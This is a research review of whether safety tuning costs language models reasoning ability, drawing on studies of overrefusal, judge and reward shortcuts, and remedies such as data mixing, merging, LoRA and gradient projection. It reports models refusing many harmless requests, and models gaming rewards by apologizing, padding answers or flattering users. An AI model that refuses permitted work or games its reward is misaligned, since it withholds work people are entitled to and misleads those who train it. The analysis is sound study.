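At least in biology, overrefusal seems to become less common as questions get further from hazardous topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that most wrongly refused prompts were close to hazardous knowledge, and that overly cautious models seldom refused clearly harmless biology prompts. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained to give hazardous answers only after a special marker. Without the marker, it refused 25.3% of MMLU virology questions and 0.1% of MMLU questions outside science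 and technology.

### Could refusals explain losses in arithmetic?

GSM8K questions are about topics such as shopping, wages and travel times, so a model should have little reason to refuse them. Kim and colleagues measured an 8.3-point drop in Llama's score after harmlessness tuning. If Llama solved about 80% of the problems beforehand, it would have had to refuse about one in ten for refusals alone to explain the drop.

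That is the same as the 10% refusal probability Lu and colleagues found for the hurricane question, but the two figures aren't comparable. Kim and colleagues had their models write the most probable answer, so a 10% chance of refusing wouldn't have affected the score. More importantly, Llama lost just as much on GSM8K after helpfulness tuning, and there is no comparable reason to expect that tuning to teach it to refuse. Refusals are therefore a poor explanation for most of Llama's loss.

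Refusals are harder to rule out as the cause for Qwen, whose harmlessness copy solved 41 fewer problems than its helpfulness copy. If the model would otherwise have solved 80% of the problems it refused, about 50 extra refusals among the 1,319 problems would explain the gap. This still seems unlikely, since Qwen-2.5-7B refused less than 1% of the borderline prompts in the audit before any such tuning. But harmlessness tuning on HH-RLHF could have raised that rate. Searching the saved answers for refusals would take a few minutes.

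The much larger losses in reasoning models should also be checked for refusals. Competition mathematics problems look no more dangerous than shopping problems, so resemblance to harmful prompts can't easily explain why s1.1-32B lost more than 40 points on MATH500 after training on DirectRefusal. Some of its answers may still be refusals, if the model learned to open its thinking with the stock refusal whatever the question. Counting the refusals would separate them from attempts that failed because the model did too little reasoning.

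## Shortcuts in judges and preference labels

A model may also refuse too often because refusals received high scores during training. In a judge shortcut, a judge or reward model gives a response a high score for a surface feature, such as an apology, even if the response lacks the quality that feature suggests. Training then teaches the model to produce the feature.

Harmlessness is unusually easy to satisfy with a shortcut, because a refusal is safe for almost any prompt. Helpfulness has shortcuts too, such as padding, but no single response is helpful for every prompt, so the model still has to write about the right subject.

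### How a reward can favour refusal

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that has this flaw on purpose. Its main part depends only on the kind of prompt and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase:

| Prompt | Refusal phrase | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

With equal numbers of each kind, a model that refuses everything earns 1.17 points per prompt, more than half of the 2.17 that a perfect policy would earn. Answering everything loses 0.33 points per prompt. The reward also favours refusal when the model can't tell a risky prompt from a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that the prompt is risky, refusing earns more on average when

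$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above one third. The model would therefore refuse some prompts that are almost twice as likely to be harmless as risky.

Bai and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On new prompts, one model's harmlessness score was near the top of the range in their comparison data, while its helpfulness score was still in the ordinary range. They concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness, and partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts.

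The training algorithm may matter too. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tuned models separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then combined the weight changes. They did this once with DPO and once with PPO for each of three starting models. The PPO versions scored higher on harmlessness but refused 70% to 83% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% to 26% for the DPO versions. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimizes the harmlessness reward.

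A reward model also scored two of the three PPO versions higher on helpfulness than their DPO counterparts. The helpfulness prompts included questions from the set that the PPO versions often refused, so this reward model apparently didn't penalize refusals much.

### Reward models that reverse each other's preferences

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Those trained on helpfulness data had probably learned to favour responses that engage with the request, and such responses often lose in the harmlessness data.

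Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

This conflict is a good reason to expect that tuning for one goal alone will hurt the other, but no particular reason to expect worse mathematics. The reward models' scores conflict over which requests should be answered, not over which answers are correct.

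### How much an apology sways a judge

Researchers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much irrelevant features sway such judges, using 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts and 11 judges from 2024 or earlier. They added an apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged response, reworded a response to make it longer, or swapped the order of the two responses.

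They measured the effect in two ways. In one test, the judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the other test, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how far a model's win rate moved when they altered its responses. These are the results for six of the judges:

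| Judge | Apology, altered copies | Apology, different models | Order, different models | Longer wording, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | −1 |

For order, a positive number means that the judge favoured whichever response came first.

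The effect of apologies reported in the paper's abstract, up to 98%, comes from comparisons between altered copies of the same response. In comparisons between different models, an apology never changed the win rate by more than 15 points. A small bonus for apologies would be consistent with both results, since it would decide nearly every comparison between copies of the same response but only the close ones between different responses.

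The larger figure may still be relevant to training, because developers often build preference pairs by sampling several responses from one model. If those responses are similar, an apology could determine many of the labels. But the apology in this experiment preceded an otherwise unchanged response, even when that response was harmful. A model trained on such labels might learn to apologize and then comply, which would make it less safe without necessarily making it worse at reasoning.

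The order of the responses had the largest effect in comparisons between different models, but running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels this effect. A preference for apologies is harder to remove, and checking a judge against human labels may not reveal it. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with people of any judge (71%) but strongly favoured apologies. Apologies hardly affected Command R Plus's judgments, although it tied for the lowest agreement (62%).

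Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested juries of several judges that decided by majority vote. The most robust jury had three members, two of them chosen partly because they favoured opposite positions. It agreed with people 70% of the time and was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Two of its members, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, favoured apologies, and the third was almost indifferent, so the vote couldn't cancel that preference.

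Newer judges may do better, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined a "refusal-cue shortcut" in guard models, which check content for safety.

### Shortcuts to looking helpful

Judges of helpfulness have similar weaknesses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that language models judging general answer quality tended to favour long answers, even when shorter ones were clearer or more accurate. When the researchers padded answers with repetitive lists, all the judges tested sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that bullet points, unnecessary jargon and agreement with the user's opinions can also win approval.

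People take shortcuts too. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Their reward models also strongly preferred a polished explanation of US presidential elections that put the total number of electors at 270, instead of 538, to a reply saying the model didn't know the answer. Like the OpenAssistant reward model's low scores for hedging, this preference could train a model not to express uncertainty.

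Both kinds of failure can appear in the same system. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of dialogue models that exploited their reward, and labels some responses "overly cautious" and others "overly verbose". Safety tuning therefore can't be worse than helpfulness tuning merely because its rewards have shortcuts.

The shortcuts could still raise or lower reasoning scores. A model that learns to write more may also write out more of its working, which could raise its score on GSM8K. This may partly explain why the PPO models that Ivison and colleagues trained did better at reasoning. A model that learns to refuse or cut its answers short would lose points on the same test.

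But this may reflect the tests as much as the models. A model that has learned to flatter users might accept a user's wrong solution, and GSM8K wouldn't detect this because its problems don't include a user's opinion. Standard reasoning tests could therefore make helpfulness tuning look less harmful than it is.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A preference dataset can contain a shortcut even without a biased judge. If one model always writes the chosen response and another the rejected one, the model in training can learn to tell the two models' responses apart instead of learning what makes a response safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *More is Less* that this happens when developers build safety data from several models' responses.

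They gave six models of seven or eight billion parameters the same supervised fine-tuning, then used DPO on 10,000 safety prompts with pairs made in different ways. They tested each tuned model on 100 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response its highest score for harm. These are the averages over the six models:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
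|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the original dataset | The model's own | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's answer | The model's own | 54.8% |
| Reward model's favourite from six models | Its least favourite | 28.3% |
| Reward model's favourite from 11 models | Its least favourite | 22.2% |
| Original human label | Original human label | 25.7% |
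| Reward model's favourite of the model's own | Its least favourite | 14.3% |

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. When the model being trained wrote both responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier often confused the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4o data let the model learn surface patterns instead of safety. Pairs that were very hard to separate didn't give the best safety either, perhaps because the two responses in some pairs were about equally safe.

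The researchers couldn't identify the surface pattern. With the human-chosen answers, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. Each test used 100 requests, which gives each rate a standard error of about five points, so these differences could be due to chance.

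Poor labels may explain more of the failure than mixed sources do. The three worst methods always reject the model's own response, even when it is a good refusal. Letting a reward model choose from a mixed pool cut successful attacks by roughly half or more, and restricting the pool to the model's own responses made a smaller further difference. The human-chosen answers came from the SafeRLHF data, and GPT-4o mini rated most of the chosen answers in the related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as unsafe. Unsafe chosen answers can't explain the poor result with GPT-4o's answers, though, since GPT-4o presumably refuses most harmful requests.

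The study also provides evidence that refusal phrases are a poor measure of safety. It reports both GPT-4o's harm scores and a check that counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase. By this check, models trained on responses from all 11 models refused about 64% of requests and those trained on their own responses refused 46%, but GPT-4o judged the second group safer.

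### Did general scores rise?

In *More is Less*, each of the six models' average scores over five tests differed by no more than about a point depending on whether GPT-4o or the model itself had written the chosen responses. These scores support a weaker conclusion than the abstract, which says that data from several models improves performance on general tasks. Such an improvement would be strong evidence against a simple link between shortcuts and lost reasoning, because it would mean that a shortcut could damage safety while other abilities improved.

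The average combines two opposite changes. Models trained on GPT-4o's responses scored an average of 6.3 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, than models trained on their own responses. On the other four tests, the models trained on their own responses did as well or better in every case. They led by an average of about one point on ARC and 1.7 on MMLU, though much of the MMLU lead came from a six-point gap in one Mistral model. The multi-model data therefore didn't improve science or academic knowledge.

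These scores also come from different copies of the models. Wang and colleagues ran the general tests on copies trained with UltraFeedback prompts, while the unsafe copies had trained on safety prompts. Nobody measured whether the copies that learned a shortcut in safety training had lost general ability. The study doesn't report general scores from before DPO either, so it can't show how large any alignment tax was.

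### Safe responses with the lowest helpfulness score

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that ordinary safety prompts leave a model little room to be both safe and helpful. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each safety prompt from what they call the base model. The responses were largely safe, but more than 30% got the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Sampling more responses didn't change this.

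The scoring rules make this result almost inevitable, though it looks like severe damage. The judge had to ignore whether a request was illegal or dangerous and rate only how well the response fulfilled it. The lowest score was for responses with "no useful information", so a brief refusal to help make a bomb would receive it. Taking more samples from an unchanged model also shouldn't be expected to change the share of responses at each score, although it may raise the best score.

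The study's tests on ordinary instructions are more informative. Huang and colleagues used DPO to tune copies of a Llama 3 model on safety data or helpfulness data. They then measured how often each copy gave harmless responses to harmful requests, and how often a judge preferred its answers to ordinary ones:

| Model | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
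| After safety tuning | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| After helpfulness tuning | 30.0% | 68.3% |

Safety tuning lowered the helpfulness win rate by 14.1 points, and helpfulness tuning lowered the rate of harmless responses by 16.7, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. The lower win rate could reflect worse reasoning, shorter answers or a less agreeable style. The study has no mathematics or science tests that would separate these explanations.

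It proposes combining a harmful request and a harmless one in the same prompt, so that refusing everything no longer scores well on both goals. The model trained on this data gave harmless responses to 96.5% of harmful requests and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for DPO on an ordinary mixture. The new pairs also came from the model's own responses, while the ordinary mixture used existing pairs. *More is Less* found that switching to the model's own responses could improve safety by itself, so the new prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

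### From a shortcut to lost reasoning

A shortcut learned on safety prompts lowers a mathematics score only if it changes how the model handles mathematics. The model might refuse some problems or stop writing out its working, but these studies didn't test for either. They provide good evidence that flawed rewards and labels can produce unsafe or unhelpful models, but very little evidence about reasoning.

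In DPO, an easy shortcut might even limit the damage from training. The gradient from each preference pair is scaled by $1-\sigma(\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. If the model learns a surface cue that raises $\beta m$ to 5, this factor drops from 0.5 to 0.007, and the pair has almost no further effect on the model's safety or its other abilities. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent limit as long as the model keeps finding responses with higher rewards, which may be why the PPO models refused so much more.

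A strong shortcut also probably doesn't explain Qwen's extra loss in mathematics after harmlessness tuning. Kim and colleagues used DPO on fixed human labels, so no judge model could have introduced a preference for apologies. If the labels had contained an easy cue, the tuned model should have predicted them well on new pairs, but its preference accuracy reached only 52.2%. However, this measure could miss a learned cue because it compares the probabilities of whole responses, which also depend on their length.

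Researchers could test this directly by adding the shortcuts on purpose. They could make three versions of one set of preference pairs: one unchanged, one with an apology added to every chosen response, and one with padding added instead. They could then tune a copy of the same model on each version and compare the copies on GSM8K and GPQA. If the apology lowered reasoning scores more than the padding did, that would suggest safety tuning's typical shortcut is the more harmful one.

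## What data mixing, regularization and other remedies achieve

Remedies for lost reasoning can also help explain why it was lost. If adding harmless conversations to the safety data prevents the loss, the data were probably too narrow. If limiting how far the weights can move prevents it, training was probably changing them more than necessary. Rewriting refusals in the model's own words also tested a possible cause, but OpenAI's safe completions can't be used this way because OpenAI published no reasoning scores for them.

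A remedy may preserve reasoning only because the model learned less about safety, so the safety results matter too. If the remedy works just as well on helpfulness tuning, its success is not evidence that safety tuning harms reasoning in a distinct way.

### Adding harmless examples

A model trained only on refusals quickly learns to refuse most harmless requests too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on refusals of harmful requests in Arabic, then tested them on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. Three of the models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts within 10 updates, and the other two did so within 30.

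Mixing in harmless prompts with ordinary answers prevented this collapse. For each model, the researchers tried several proportions and picked the run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing at least 90% of harmful ones. In four of the five selected runs, 95% of the training examples were harmless.

| Model | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after |
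|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% | 16.5% | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% | 14.0% | 74.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 79.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 22.6% | 71.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

ALLaM and Fanar improved on both counts, but the other three models refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. As in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, refusals spread even though harmless examples greatly outnumbered examples of refusal. The study has no mathematics or science tests, so it can't show how the mixtures affected reasoning.

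*Tülu 3* (2024) presents an openly published recipe for turning Llama 3.1 models into assistants, and tests it by repeating the supervised fine-tuning with one kind of data left out at a time. Most skills stayed roughly the same without the safety data, and only the safety average changed much. Leaving out WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made most skills slightly but noticeably worse. The results for this mixture therefore suggest that ordinary conversations improve general skills, but they aren't evidence that safety data damage those skills.

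Adding general data to safety tuning doesn't always protect general skills, and can even weaken them. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, which left its GPQA score at 34.2%. When they added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, the score fell to 23.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The StrongReject safety score also fell, from 90.5 to 70.4. GPQA has only 198 questions, and its score fell much less or not at all when they used DPO, so the exact size of the loss isn't reliable.

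### Mixing helpful and harmless preferences

Thakkar and colleagues mixed preference data for safety and helpfulness and concluded that the mixture generally did worse than either kind alone. They used BeaverTails to tune Mistral-7b and its instruction-tuned version, separately with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Thakkar and colleagues' conclusion holds best for the test with toxic prompts, where the models trained on both kinds of data scored lowest in all four comparisons. After DPO, Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 3.5 with harmlessness data, 2.2 with helpfulness data and about zero with both. If mixing had only diluted the harmlessness data, the score should have landed between the other two. They suspect that the model saw conflicting responses to similar prompts. Mixing had little effect on reasoning, though. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models trained on both kinds of data scored between the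 models trained on one kind twice and below both twice, by 0.1 and 0.8 points.

A study of a different remedy contains another test of mixing, and its baselines also bear directly on the main claim. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF to tune one copy of each model on the helpfulness rankings, another on the safety labels and a third on half of each. This is close to the comparison that the dataset's double labels make possible. These are the scores on three mathematics tests, of which OlympiadBench is the hardest:

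| Model and test | Before | Helpfulness | Safety | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 75.44 | 59.97 | 62.55 | 63.76 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 27.55 | 22.26 | 22.85 | 22.90 |
| Llama3-8B, OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 3.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.65 | 80.21 | 80.67 | 81.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 74.80 | 74.05 | 74.27 | 74.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OlympiadBench | 37.80 | 36.00 | 35.63 | 38.45 |

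On average, Llama lost 7.5 points under helpfulness tuning and 6.6 under safety tuning, while Qwen lost 1.3 and 1.2. Safety tuning did slightly less harm in both models, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Llama's 2.6-point gap on GSM8K, for example, is about 1.4 standard errors. Niu and colleagues say their error margins come from three independent runs, but the GSM8K margins match the sampling error of a single test with 1,319 questions, so the real variation between training runs could be larger.

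The Llama result is more informative because Llama's safety tuning worked. The share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled fell from 34% to 15%. Qwen's safety tuning largely failed, and the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 13.8% to 18.3%. The two copies may also have trained on different numbers of pairs, since a safety label can rank two answers only if exactly one is safe. Even so, these results make the extra loss that Kim and colleagues found in Qwen under harmlessness tuning look less like a general pattern.

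Tuning on the half-and-half mixture lowered mathematics scores less than tuning for either goal alone, though the difference was small for Llama and about a point for Qwen. But it left Llama less safe than before any tuning, with the success rate of attacks on HarmBench rising from 7.5% to 15.6%.

### Training on 5% of the pairs

Kim and colleagues developed a method for choosing the pairs least likely to cause forgetting. It gives each pair three risk scores. Two are based on the reference margin and the difference in length, which the team had linked to forgetting. The third measures how much the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general tests. Pairs with vocabulary similar to the tests caused no extra forgetting, but the model learned less from them. Preference accuracy rose by 1.7 points on the most similar fifth of the data and by 3.8 on the least similar fifth. The method puts the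 three scores on a common scale, adds them and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

A fair judgement of the method depends on the comparison with a random 5%. The table shows the average loss on the five general tests and the gain in preference accuracy, in points:

| Model and goal | Loss, all pairs | Loss, random 5% | Loss, selected 5% | Gain, all pairs | Gain, random 5% | Gain, selected 5% |
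|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

For Llama's harmlessness tuning, training on the random 5% achieved 97% of the reduction in loss. In the other three cases, the figure was between 58% and 73%, so most of the benefit comes from training less. With batches of 128 pairs, three passes take about 1,000 updates on the full data and about 50 on 5% of it. Those 50 updates gave Llama 81% of its full gain in harmlessness, with 20% of the loss.

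Careful selection reduced the loss by a further 0.2 to 1.2 points. Each of these differences could be due to chance, although all four are in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on held-out questions from the same five tests, which gave it an advantage over random selection. Careful selection more clearly improved how well the models learned the preferences, especially for harmlessness, where the selected pairs raised Qwen's accuracy by more than twice as much as the random ones. The method also takes little compute, requiring at most one pass of the untuned model over the data.

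Both remedies worked for helpfulness tuning as well as harmlessness tuning. With the selected pairs, the average score on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K changed by less than a point in all four cases. Harmlessness tuning still scored about half a point lower than helpfulness tuning in each model, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Much of the loss in the original experiment seems to have come from training for too long on unsuitable pairs, for either goal.

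### A stronger penalty on change

In DPO, raising $\beta$ strengthens the pull towards the reference model. Suppose training continues until $\sigma(\beta m)$ reaches 0.9 for some pair, where $m$ is the margin between the two log-ratios, so that $\beta m\approx 2.2$. With $\beta=0.5$, the margin must reach 4.4, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 80. With $\beta=0.1$, it must reach 22, which multiplies the odds by more than three billion. Spread over a 200-token response, a margin of 22 is a change of only 0.11 per token in log probability.

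Kim and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. Lower values generally helped the models learn the preferences, and higher values preserved more general ability. Across this range, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off than the alternatives, an improvement that changing $\beta$ did not achieve.

Niu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a safety classifier's verdict as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the models became very safe but lost a lot of general ability. Adding the penalty preserved most of that ability but removed much of the safety improvement. The penalty applies to responses to the safety prompts, which are the responses that training is supposed to change.

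Chen and colleagues found in *Retaining by Doing* that removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference, but they rewarded correct answers to ordinary tasks. A safety classifier will also accept responses that are safe but otherwise useless, so the penalty may have had more to prevent in safety training.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Model merging limits change after training is over. In its simplest form, developers average the weights from before and after tuning:

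$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Interpolating between the weights of the original and tuned models gives the original model at $\lambda=0$ and the tuned one at $\lambda=1$. Kim and colleagues list this method among the established remedies for forgetting and cite *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* by Lin and colleagues (2024) as an early example.

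Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested merging on models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, both on safety data. This training had lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9, and merging raised it to 60.4, recovering 69% of the loss. But merging also lowered Qwen's StrongReject safety score from 95.5 to 73.4, which erased 44% of the improvement from training. For Llama, merging recovered 78% of the loss on IFEval and erased 38% of the improvement on StrongReject. A developer who can accept a somewhat less safe model may find this worthwhile, especially since merging needs no further training. Merging didn't restore reasoning, however. Qwen scored 34.2 on GPQA originally, 31.0 after safety training and 31.1 after merging.

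Merging isn't specific to safety tuning. Thakkar and colleagues merged models tuned for different preferences and report improvements over the individual models.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA restricts the form of the change. What it adds to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where $r$ is the rank. The scale of the update is set by $\alpha$. Full training of a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix can change 25 million numbers independently, while a rank-one update has only 10,000 numbers to adjust.

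In experiments by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, rank-one updates were enough to teach refusal. When they trained every weight of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the changes in most layers were spread over dozens of directions. With LoRA, the model's reasoning scores generally fell as the rank increased. Updating only 16 of the middle layers did about as well on AIME and GPQA as updating all 48.

The best LoRA versions of the 7-billion-parameter model beat the original on every reasoning test, but their safety scores were about three percentage points lower than after full training. With LoRA, the larger model was as safe as after full training but lost a little reasoning ability. LoRA also uses less memory and computation per update.

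Some of the loss that LoRA prevented was probably refusal. Coding tests often supply the first words of the answer, which forces the model to begin writing code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it hid that the fully trained model would often refuse without it.

LoRA didn't protect the models that Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO with LoRA, Qwen's GPQA score fell from 34.2% to 21.0% and Llama's from 22.9% to 10.3%. With full training, Qwen scored 31.0% and Llama 26.9%. Since guessing would get about 25%, the LoRA-trained Llama must often have failed to give a usable answer. It also scored 99.9 on StrongReject, so it may have been refusing indiscriminately.

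A low rank limits the number of directions in which each matrix can change, but the model can still change a lot in those directions. LoRA's success on DirectRefusal therefore supports the idea that full training makes unnecessary changes, but it does not show that LoRA is a dependable remedy. Thakkar and colleagues used LoRA or QLoRA for both goals, and most of their instruction-tuned models lost little under either.

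### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient projection tries to remove only the changes that interfere with other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues took 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. Every few updates, they computed the gradient of the model's loss on each set. They then subtracted from every safety gradient $g$ the part that lay in the plane of these two reference gradients:

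$$\tilde g=g-UU^\top g$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the plane. With a single reference gradient $h$, the formula becomes

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

A model with two weights illustrates gradient projection. Suppose the safety gradient is $g=(2,1)$ and the gradient of the loss on mathematics is $h=(-1,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update changes the weights by $(-0.2,-0.1)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the safety loss by 0.5 but raises the mathematics loss by 0.1. Since $g\cdot h=-1$ and $\|h\|^2=2$, the projected gradient is $(1.5,1.5)$ and the update becomes $(-0.15,-0.15)$. To the same approximation, the mathematics loss no longer changes and the safety loss falls by 0.45, which is 90% of the original reduction.

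Projection also removes changes that would have helped both goals. If $h$ were $(1,1)$, the ordinary update would lower both losses, but the projection would leave only $(0.5,-0.5)$, which makes a tenth of the progress on safety. Sun, Liu and colleagues avoid this in *SAVeR²* by projecting only when $g\cdot h$ is negative. With either method, the guarantee holds only for small steps and only on the reference data.

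For Qwen after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, projection raised the IFEval score from 51.9 to 64.0, almost its original level, while safety on StrongReject rose slightly. The GPQA score barely changed, from 31.0 to 31.3. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection raised the "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure is the average percentage change on ten tests, so tests with very low starting scores affect it heavily. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The method clearly preserved instruction following, but the results provide little evidence about reasoning.

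What the model retained depended largely on the choice of reference data. In a separate test with DPO, using only the truthful examples kept the SimpleQA score at 3.2%, close to the original 3.3%, while using only the helpful ones left it at 1.9%. Supervised fine-tuning took 2 hours and 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour and 49 minutes without it, and just over 4 hours with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

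### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Niu and colleagues' own remedy, null-space policy optimization, protects what each layer computes. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that a layer receives while the model reads general text. If a change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer's outputs on that text stay the same. Suppose a layer has two inputs and mathematics problems always produce inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. Raising the first weight by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.1 has no effect on them, because $0.2\times1-0.1\times2=0$. If a harmful request produces the inputs $(1,0)$, the same change raises the output by 0.2. Training can therefore alter the response to the harmful request without affecting mathematics.

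Niu and colleagues ran the untuned model on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming to find which changes to permit during safety training. For each layer, they computed the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and kept those with eigenvalues near zero, which are the directions the model hardly uses on general text. During GRPO on safety prompts, they projected every gradient onto these directions and dropped the KL penalty.

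Successful attacks on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. Llama's average on the three mathematics tests stayed at 36.2, and Qwen's rose from 64.8 to 65.3. The same algorithm without the projection or a KL penalty had greatly reduced both models' general ability, so much of this result is due to the projection. Among these remedies, this one provides the strongest evidence that safety training and reasoning can use different parts of a model.

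The mathematics examples came from GSM8K, which was also one of the tests, but scores on MATH and OlympiadBench held up about as well. A larger reference sample preserved more general ability but made the models less safe, because it left fewer directions free for safety training. The projection added little training time. Each step for Llama took 85 seconds, compared with 81 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 108 for GRPO with one.

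The study doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. The reward came entirely from a safety classifier, which would presumably have rated a refusal of any prompt as safe. The models could therefore have kept their mathematics scores while refusing many harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of imitating them

Jia and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same STAR-1 prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own thinking and answers, and a general reward model trained on human and AI preferences scored them. This reward model could therefore also reward clear or helpful writing.

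| Model and training | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average | Safety (AttaQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 | 54.5 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 7B, imitation | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 | 54.5 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement learning | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 | 55.9 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 | 67.7 | 0.73 |
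| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 | 68.1 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 | 68.5 | 0.81 |

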